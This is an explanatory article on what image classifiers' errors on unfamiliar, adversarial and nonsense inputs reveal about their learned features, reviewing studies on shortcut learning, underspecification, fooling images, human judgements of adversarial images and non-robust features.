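# What a Neural Network's Failures on Unfamiliar Inputs Reveal About What It Has Learned

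## What counts as a failure outside the training distribution, and when is it evidence?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through many layers of simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called weights control those calculations, and a training procedure sets the weights from examples. These networks recognise objects, grade scans of the retina and process text. They also give wrong answers to inputs unlike their training data, and some of these answers look bizarre to people. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses how a network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach if most cows in its training photographs stood on grass. This error seems to show that the network has learned to detect, in part, grass rather than cows, but whether it does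 show this depends on what else could have caused the error.

### Training, testing and what the score leaves open

To train an image classifier, engineers collect photographs and label each one, usually with the name of the main object. The network computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the label, and the training procedure repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's rule for telling cats from dogs is whatever calculation the final weights carry out, and nobody writes it down. The rule relies on features, which are quantities computed from the input that a network can use to predict the label.

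The training distribution is the process that produced the data, including which cameras, subjects, websites and labellers contributed and how often each kind of image turns up. Engineers set aside a random part of the collection before training and test the finished network on these held-out images. A good score is evidence that the network will do well on further images from the same process, but not on out-of-distribution inputs, which that process would rarely or never produce. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes explicit that whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data. It doesn't depend on the network's answer, so a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

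Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset of images that each contained a star or a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, moons in the top left or bottom right, and the stars were larger. A network could therefore sort the images by shape, by number of white pixels or by location. All three rules work on both the training images and the held-out images, so the held-out score can't show which one a network has learned. A simple three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers broke the link between location and object. A rule like this, which works on the training data but differs from the intended rule elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

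A shortcut can be a sensible solution. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of a learner that must recognise strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training set contains only two such strings, listing them can be shorter than stating the general rule, so a learner biased towards short descriptions may learn the list instead.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used this ambiguity to explain failures more generally. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different networks with about the same held-out performance. An older explanation was that networks fail because they rely on features that predict well in training but not in use. For instance, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions help a network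 predict the diagnosis in training but will be missing when the network is used to make diagnoses. That explanation implies that two networks trained in the same way should show the same defects.

D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly the same held-out accuracy often behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the random elements of training. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's held-out accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on such corrupted images. The copies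 also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with about 25% of the ordinary test images from the same classes.

More training data does not always settle which rule a network has learned. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, using images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects the left digit if it is small (0 to 4) and the right one if it is large (5 to 9), and the label records whether the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a rule based only on ink color gave the same labels as a rule based on the digits' shapes. Networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made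 no errors on held-out ones. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks departed from the shape rule on 26% of the edits, as often as the ink rule does. Giving one digit in ten a random hue in the training images reduced that figure to 3%.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also proved that more data of the old kind could not have helped. If two rules agree on everything the training process can produce but disagree on some share of the edited images, any rule a learner returns must differ from at least one of them on at least half of that share, because no answer can match both. This is true however large the training set is. In the experiment, it helped to add a different kind of data, in which ink and shape did not always go together.

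### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

"Out-of-distribution" covers many kinds of unfamiliar data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that this ambiguity lets people mistake progress on one kind for progress on all of them. Sorting unfamiliar inputs by how they arose makes it easier to use errors as evidence.

Natural shifts arise without anyone designing them, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, a car drives in a new city, or a speaker has a different accent. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease and differed only in how their final round of training started. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Errors under natural shifts matter most in practice, but they are hard to interpret because lighting, background, equipment and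 patients may all have changed at once.

In a constructed test, the experimenter takes two cues that agree throughout the training data and makes images in which they point to different classes, as with a star in one of the moon's corners. Rules based on these cues then predict different answers, which makes the result much easier to interpret.

An adversarial example is made by searching for a change to an input, usually a very slight one, that makes a network answer wrongly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as small but intentionally worst-case. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda and an altered copy. The two look identical to the human eye, but the network gives the right answer only for the original.

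Nonsense images contain no object that people can recognise, yet a network assigns them to a class with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced them with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the images that score best, and with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Some of the results looked like television static, and networks labelled them as familiar objects, such as a lion, with 99.99% confidence.

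### A failure needs a standard

A failure is an output that differs from a stated standard, usually the label people would give. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the standard as an "oracle", an ideal labeller that assigns every input either to a class or to a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. An error is any disagreement with the oracle on an input that has a label. In practice, people have to supply the oracle's labels, but researchers often skip this step and assume that a small change to an image doesn't change its true label.

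That assumption can fail. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, so a network that still answers "3" is now wrong. They also examined a network that does very well by the standard of the original labels. For 87% of test images, it is mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original's correct label when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On images altered within that limit so that people would see a different digit, the network agreed with people in 60% of cases when a program made the alterations and in 12% when the researchers made them by hand.

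Some inputs have no correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Any class it names will be wrong. An ordinary classifier must likewise pick a class for a nonsense image, so only its confidence needs explaining. A fairer test would let the network reject every class. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) let both networks and human volunteers report several handwritten digits in an image or none. Some networks still confidently detected digits in images that meant nothing to people.

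The labels on ordinary photographs are also less reliable than one might expect. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked images from 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that about 5% fit none of the 1,000 classes, while roughly 40% fit more than one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents a relabelled version of ImageNet's whole validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. It counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's valid labels, so the new scores are not comparable with a decade of earlier ones.

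Mislabelled images also accumulate, alongside hard ones, in test sets made of images that networks get wrong, because a network that identifies a mislabelled image correctly is scored as wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. The estimate is rough because some of the images come from ObjectNet, where the label records what the photographer set out to photograph, so a "wrong" label may just mean that nobody can make out the object.

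### When an error is evidence

Suppose every training image shows either a red circle, labelled "circle", or a blue square, labelled "square". A network that classifies by shape and one that classifies by colour would both score 100% on these images and on held-out images of the same kind. They would label blue circles and red squares differently, and the correct label is still the shape. Neither would apply its rule perfectly to such unfamiliar images, so we assume the colour network gets 95% of them wrong and the shape network 5%. A third hypothesis is that unfamiliar images merely confuse the network being tested, so it gets half of them wrong.

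| Hypothesis | Chance of an error on a conflict image | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour rule | 95% | 5% |
| Shape rule | 5% | 95% |
| Confusion | 50% | 50% |

Under Bayes' rule, we update the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each hypothesis. One error has a probability of 0.95 under the colour rule and 0.05 under the shape rule, so it turns even odds into 19 to 1 for colour. Its probability under confusion is 0.5, so it turns even odds between colour and confusion into only 1.9 to 1 for colour. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, a single error leaves colour at 63%, confusion at 33% and shape at 3%, which nearly rules out the shape rule but doesn't establish the colour rule.

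An error, like a correct answer, is informative to the extent that rival hypotheses assign it different probabilities. If the network labels a blue circle a circle, even odds between the shape and colour rules become 19 to 1 in favour of shape. If it labels a red circle a circle, the odds stay the same because both rules predict that answer. Red circles therefore leave the choice between the rules underspecified, however many the network labels correctly.

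Testing more conflict images helps to distinguish confusion from a consistent rule. Five errors in a row favour the colour rule over confusion by about 25 to 1. Five errors in ten images would favour confusion over either pure rule by roughly 4,000 to 1, although a network that weighs both cues might produce the same mixture. These figures assume that the images are independent trials, and five near-copies of one blue circle would not be independent.

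When there are more than two classes, which wrong answer a network gives is also evidence. Suppose there are ten classes, and a confused network errs half the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. It gives each wrong class about 5.6% of the time. A network that follows colour 95% of the time is then 17 times as likely as the confused one to give the wrong class that matches the colour, compared with 1.9 times as likely if there were only two classes. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted one of three classes. They then tested the networks on images with every combination of cues, and scored the answers against each cue in turn as if it were the correct label. The networks scored near 100% for colour. Two of the three network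 designs scored 33.3% for the other cues, which is the level of guessing, and confusion would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Wrong labels make errors weaker evidence. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard are mislabelled. If the same share of the conflict images carried the wrong one of the two labels, a shape network would appear to err on 37% of them and a colour network on 63%. One recorded error would then favour colour by 1.7 to 1 rather than 19 to 1.

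Adversarial examples need care for a different reason, because they come from a search that continues until it finds an error. The search is likely to succeed under almost any hypothesis about what the network has learned, so its success alone is weak evidence for any of them. The useful evidence is how small a change was enough, which wrong class the network output, and whether a network not used in the search also misclassifies the altered image.

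To tell hypotheses apart, it makes sense to test them on inputs where they disagree. Golan and colleagues did this to compare networks as models of human vision. They generated images that one network classified as, say, a 7 and another as a 3, and asked people what they saw. Any answer had to count against at least one of the two networks. The networks disagreed little or not at all on ordinary digits, so those images could hardly separate them. Golan and colleagues note that the ideal method would choose each image by how much the response should reduce uncertainty about which model is right, but that this is difficult to calculate for such complex networks.

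These ratios can compare only the hypotheses that someone has listed. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other also requiring them to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings such as ")(", which balance in number but do not nest, many networks followed the counting rule or the nesting rule, as the researchers had expected. A third group went by the first symbol. That rule gets half of the negative training strings wrong, so these networks cannot have been using it on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar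 strings. If they are right, an error on an unfamiliar input can reveal something a network has learned and still mislead anyone who assumes that the network uses the same rule on familiar inputs.

A pattern of failures can therefore be interpreted in three ways. It may be noise, meaning that the failures are accidents of the sample, the random seed or the test, and a second network trained in the same way might not repeat them. It may be signal, meaning that the failures come from a feature that does predict the label in the training distribution, whether or not people can perceive it. Or it may be an artefact, meaning a systematic, repeatable pattern produced by the interaction between the input and the network's way of processing it.

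## Are a network's answers to strange images arbitrary?

Users of the website PicBreeder had evolved recognisable pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues used a network's scores in place of the users' choices, hoping to get similar pictures. Instead they got patterns that meant nothing to people but that the network labelled with near certainty. If such labels are arbitrary, a second network should give different ones, and people should be unable to guess them. If the labels follow a rule, it may depend on visible features of objects, or just on something like how often each label occurred in training.

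### The first nonsense images

Nguyen and colleagues gave their evolutionary algorithm two ways of encoding an image. One stored every pixel separately and produced the static-like images. The other calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which favours stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Static rarely fooled AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 rounds of selection, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 22%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. After only 5,000 rounds, the regular patterns reached a median of 88%, similar to the figure for natural photographs.

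Many of the regular patterns contained some feature of the object named in the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Some patterns repeated one element many times, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should have become less confident as the buttons multiplied, because real photographs rarely show so many. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the structure of whole objects.

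The researchers also tested the images on a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On average, it gave 64% of the images the same label as the first network had. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on only 17% to 21% of each other's images. Even that is far above the 0.1% expected if the second network picked evenly at random from the 1,000 possible labels, so the labels were not just accidents of one network. The extreme confidence was more specific to one network, since the two networks with the same design gave the same label with over 99% confidence to only 6% of the images.

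The researchers' main explanation was that a classifier learns what separates the classes from each other, which need not include what members of a class look like. It can then label many images "starfish" that look nothing like one. They tried to reduce these errors by adding nonsense images to the training data as an extra class. For ImageNet, this cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88% to 12%. For handwritten digits, it made no difference even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining. The improvement on ImageNet was also limited, because the retrained network had learned to detect the style of the image generator. It put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the nonsense class.

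### The drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, networks' answers tend to approach a single constant answer. This differs from the common view, which results like those above helped to form, that networks give erratic and overconfident answers to anything unfamiliar. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on blurred or noisy pictures, sketches, skin photographs from other countries and reviews by other customers. They counted a test set as more unfamiliar the more easily a simple classifier could learn to tell its inputs from the training inputs.

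This constant is the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input, where "best" means the lowest average loss on the training data. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose that 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs, and that a network gives "cat" the same probability *q* for every image. Its average loss is

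L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this function is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*). It equals zero when 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.3*q*, so *q* = 0.7. The slope is negative below that value and positive above it, so the loss is lowest there. The loss at *q* = 0.7 is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 1.39 for a network that always gives "cat" a probability of 99%. By the same reasoning, with more classes the loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

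A network that has drifted all the way to this constant would call every strange image a cat with 70% confidence, so it would misclassify all of the dogs and none of the cats. These errors would come from the label frequencies alone, though someone who looked only at the errors might conclude that the network had learned some feature of cats that strange dogs share. A network that relies on ear shape and one that relies on fur texture would both end up at 70%, so the answer doesn't reveal which feature a network uses. Retraining the network on equal numbers of cats and dogs would test whether the label frequencies caused the errors. If they did, the preference for "cat" should disappear.

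Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and then adds numbers called biases, which do not depend on the input. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few of the directions in which a signal can vary. Signals from familiar inputs lie largely along those directions, while signals from unfamiliar inputs do so less. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore gets weaker from layer to layer, and the biases increasingly determine the output. The researchers calculated the output for a signal of zero at a late layer, and it was close to the constant.

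In a classifier with equally common classes, outputs that simply shrink towards zero look much the same as outputs that move towards the best constant answer. To rule out simple shrinkage, Kang and colleagues also trained networks to output an estimate together with its uncertainty. On stranger inputs the uncertainty grew, which fits the best constant answer for that loss but would not result from shrinkage alone.

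One exception to this drift is better evidence about a network's features than the drift itself. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces in photographs, a network trained to estimate people's ages gave estimates closer to its constant. When they scattered stray bright and dark pixels over the faces, its estimates rose away from the constant. They suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They did not test this, but a network that relies on texture would be much more likely to make this error than one that relies on, say, hair colour.

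When a network's output is an unbounded number, its predictions can also grow extremely large far from the training data instead of drifting toward a middling value. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) analyses idealised, infinitely wide networks and shows that, for a standard design, there is always some training set that causes this growth. Adding a single layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the signals within a layer, prevents it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the growth and the drift as two forms of the same failure, because the network doesn't compute the process that generated the data in either case. It adds that the drift may be more dangerous, since a plausible answer arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

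### How far a network's classes extend

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) seems to show that networks commonly give confident answers to nonsense images. Such answers should be rare if networks tend to become less certain as inputs become stranger. The paper defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. For cats, this set includes any cat photographs that the network labels as cats with that much confidence, along with any other images it labels the same way.

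Nobody can list all these images, so the researchers sampled them. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. They started from noise, drawing every number at random between 0 and 1. They then calculated how each number affected the probability of the chosen class, shifted all the numbers slightly in the direction that raised this probability, and reset any number below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. They repeated these steps until the probability passed 0.9.

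To find out in how many directions the samples spread, Salvatore and colleagues used the participation ratio. One first finds a set of perpendicular directions in the space of images along which the samples vary independently of each other (in the sense of being uncorrelated), and measures the variance λ along each. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ).

If the samples have the same variance λ in ten directions and none in the others, the ratio is (10λ)²/(10λ²) = 10. If they vary in only two directions, and the variance in one is nine times that in the other, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2. The ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in, with little weight on directions that have little variance.

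The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network with 95% accuracy on ordinary test images, and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that a network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They also offer this as an explanation of adversarial examples, because if the "cat" set spreads in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must lie close to some member of it.

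The figure of 3,060 depends on where the search starts. Pure noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and the participation ratio estimated from a million noise images, the number of samples in the full dataset, would be about 3,063. In the standard network, the search hardly had to change the noise before the probability passed 0.9, so the samples were still almost pure noise and their participation ratio mostly describes the starting images. The experiment does show that a random noise image typically has a close neighbour that the network confidently puts in whichever class the researchers choose. The network could not put most images in every class with this confidence, because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes. The ten sets of images therefore cannot overlap, and they cannot each take up most of the space of images.

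A control experiment also suggests that the high dimension has little to do with what a network has learned about a class. Salvatore and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to search for images that matched prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" far more closely than real photographs usually do. They did the same for a string of random letters. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528 in both cases, with no statistically detectable difference. No natural photographs correspond to the random letters, so CLIP can hardly have learned a visual concept for them.

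The comparison between networks is better evidence. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attack algorithm searches for a small change that would cause an error. Networks usually become robust through adversarial training, in which engineers train them on inputs altered to cause errors. The researchers predicted that the perceptual manifolds of more robust networks would have lower dimension and lie further from random noise, and they found both. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks.

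The starting noise cannot explain these lower figures, because here the search had to change the images drastically. For the manifolds of lowest dimension, the squared distance between the starting and final images was about 600, while the average for two unrelated noise images is 512. A few of the final images looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Still, 250 is far above the figure for photographs, and most samples from most networks looked like noise. The 18 networks also differed in their designs and training methods, so the correlation does not show whether lower dimension makes a network robust or whether adversarial training produces both.

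### Why both findings can be true

Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs that nobody had chosen for their effect on the network, while Salvatore and colleagues kept changing each image until the network became confident. To see why this matters, suppose that a network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values. For a given size of change, the score changes most when the change follows the pattern of the weights. A change in a random direction typically has about a fifty-fifth (1/√3,072) of that effect. Images chosen without a search seldom follow the pattern, but a search can find it in a few steps. A noise image can therefore get an uncertain answer close to the constant even though a very similar image gets over 90% for "cat".

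Another experiment by Kang and colleagues supports this account. They altered handwritten digits with a standard adversarial method, which uses the network's weights to choose the change. The altered digits were less familiar than ordinary test digits by the researchers' measure, but the network's answers moved further from the constant, and the signals inside the network grew stronger. Kang and colleagues suggest that the method produces signals that line up better with the weights.

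Inputs met without a search show what a network is likely to do when, for example, a camera goes out of focus, though its answer may reveal little beyond the label frequencies. Searching for inputs shows which patterns can make the network answer confidently, even if those patterns rarely occur. One way to investigate whether such a pattern has anything to do with the class the network assigns it is to ask people.

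### Can people predict the wrong labels?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told volunteers about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". They showed the volunteers images that had fooled networks, including 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' regular patterns, and had them guess the machine's answer from a set of options (a forced-choice test). In the first experiment, the options were the machine's label and a label taken at random from another image, and people picked the machine's label 74% of the time. Later experiments offered the machine's first and second choices, offered all 48 labels at once, or used other kinds of images. One of them didn't mention the machine and simply asked "What is this?"

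For most of their eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who did better than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average, which gives a very different impression.

| Task | Level of guessing | Share of people above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues |
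| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular pattern: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Regular pattern: machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Regular pattern: guess the machine's label from 48 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Regular pattern: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
| Altered digit: pick the machine's wrong answer from nine | 11% | 89% | 16% |
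| Photograph with a small altered patch: two labels | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Altered 3D object: two labels | 50% | 83% | 60% |

The tests with 48 labels show how the gap arises. Someone who guesses at random on 48 images should match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. A random guesser has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so this method would count about 45% of random guessers as agreeing with the machine. The participants did clearly better than that, but none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

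Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. One pattern looked like a chain-link fence, and most people labelled it as one. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people usually made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, which ruled out some labels but did not identify the right one.

One experiment tested whether people's agreement with a network depends on the wrong options they are offered. For example, the network labeled an image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". People saw that label alongside either three random labels or "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all fit a glowing curve. Across ten such images, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% of the time with plausible ones. Guessing would give 25%. The network assigned its own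 label over 99% confidence with all 1,000 labels available, including the plausible alternatives.

Together, the two percentages show that people can often tell which broad group of labels suits an image but can seldom tell which label in that group the network will choose. Neither percentage is a general rate of agreement between people and networks, because random alternatives make the task easy and the researchers chose the lookalikes to make it hard.

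A second experiment used two nonsense images for each class, the ones people had judged most and least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second. The network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence did not depend on a resemblance that people could see. Dujmović and colleagues then made their own static-like images with a gradient search. When people had to pick which of three images contained a given object, they did no better than chance overall, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance.

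To test whether these images exploited the quirks of a single network, the researchers selected 20 nonsense images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were lookalikes. The experiment's design partly explains the second result, because the researchers had asked other volunteers what they saw in the images and used their answers to help choose the alternatives. Even so, a pattern can evidently lead many networks to the same label without giving people enough information to identify it. Such a pattern may involve non-robust features. These features predict the label on ordinary data, but a small change to the image can reverse that relationship.

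Zhou and Firestone have a different explanation for why the networks' answers seem so odd. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can express this difference, but an ordinary classifier can't because it has to pick a class. This reasonably explains the chain-link fence and the baseball stitching, where the label fits something people can see. It doesn't explain the new static images, for which people could not find the best-fitting label even when they had to choose one.

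Zhou and Firestone also point out that people may miss some adversarial changes because their eyesight is limited, not because they classify objects differently from networks. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, since the same algorithm produced some images that people could interpret and others that they could not. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes designed to fool networks also influence what people perceive. In an earlier experiment that Dujmović and colleagues discuss, altering photographs lowered people's accuracy by less than ten percentage points when they saw them for about 70 milliseconds, whereas networks misclassified the same altered photographs with high confidence.

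### When robust classifiers disagree

These experiments used networks without adversarial training, and robust networks might respond more like people. Researchers can test this by comparing robust networks on controversial stimuli, Golan and colleagues' term for images that two models classify differently. Researchers don't have to assume a correct label when they make these images, because people label them afterwards. When both models are robust, however, searching for such images by adjusting individual pixels often produces images that people cannot recognise.

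Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching through the inputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that every image contained something like an object. They made 1,008 images on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Ten people from a group of sixty judged each image, choosing between the same two labels.

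People mostly agreed with each other. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's answers 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the time on the images made to target them. These four figures had to average 50%, however closely the classifiers matched people on other images. Each image targeted a pair of classifiers, and whichever label a person chose, one of the pair had favoured it and the other had not. Each pair therefore averaged 50% on every image, and because all four classifiers took part in equally many images, their overall scores had to average 50% too.

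The design allows one classifier to beat the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with a realistic amount of variation between individuals. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, so the other three would have had to average about 38%. The actual scores, which were nearly equal, therefore show that none of the four matched people's choices much better than the others on these images, but they don't measure how far the four as a group are from those choices.

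Better evidence of how closely networks agree with people comes from 17 other robust classifiers. The researchers had not used these to make or select the images, so the design did not fix their scores at 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so the networks were a little over halfway from guessing (50%) to the level of agreement between people. They would probably do better on ordinary photographs, because the images in this test were designed to make similar classifiers disagree. Among the 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree detectably more with people, although a sample of that size could easily miss a modest relationship.

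On average, two of the 17 classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as a classifier agreed with a person. If all the classifiers had learned the same rule, and people did not use it, the classifiers should have agreed with each other more often than with people. The result is only weak evidence against a shared rule, because images selected to make robust classifiers disagree would lower the agreement between them anyway.

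## Can a network learn correct answers from another network's mistakes?

Nine out of ten networks can agree on the label for a nonsense image when people cannot predict that label. One explanation is that the networks have all learned features that predict labels well but that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained new networks on images labeled with an earlier network's mistakes, then measured how well the new networks classified ordinary photographs. If the mistakes were arbitrary, the new networks should have done no better than guessing. They did much better, and researchers have debated the reason since.

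### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. To keep the mathematics simple, they consider two classes, with a label *y* of +1 or −1, and scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some number ρ above 0, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the data. The product is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so a useful feature points to the right class on average. It is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

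E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ can be any change from a set that the researcher allows, such as all changes below a certain size. Here an adversary picks the worst allowed change for each image, and the feature must still point to the right class on average. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the adversary can push its average below zero.

Suppose cats (+1) and dogs (−1) are equally common. A feature for ear shape takes the value +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of photographs, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A feature for a faint texture matches the label in 80% of them, which gives 0.6. Suppose also that an adversary can move the ear feature by only 0.1 but the texture feature by 1.5. The ear feature's usefulness stays at 0.7 or more, while the texture feature's can drop to −0.9, so that the texture points to the wrong class. A tiny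 change to the picture can move the texture feature this far because scaling every feature to the same variance magnifies the faint ones.

Ordinary training rewards useful features, whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expected networks to use both robust and non-robust features, and adversarial examples to work by reversing the non-robust ones. Networks trained on similar data should also learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network tends to fool another, an effect called transfer.

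### Taking the non-robust features out

If this account is right, a network trained in the ordinary way on images without useful non-robust features should be harder to fool. Nobody can delete such features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep. They treated the numbers in the last layer before its output as its features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same numbers as the first. They gave the result the first image's label. Whatever remained of the second image had no systematic connection with that label, so learning it would not help a network predict the label.

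As a control, they built another set the same way from a network without adversarial training. The attack in the last column could move an image by a distance of up to 0.25. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy under attack |
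| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The rise from 4.5% to 48.2% shows that the data, as well as the training method, affect how easily a network is fooled, but it doesn't show that the rebuilt images contain only robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an attack that could change every number in an image by up to 8/255. The network trained on rebuilt images was 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The researchers found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

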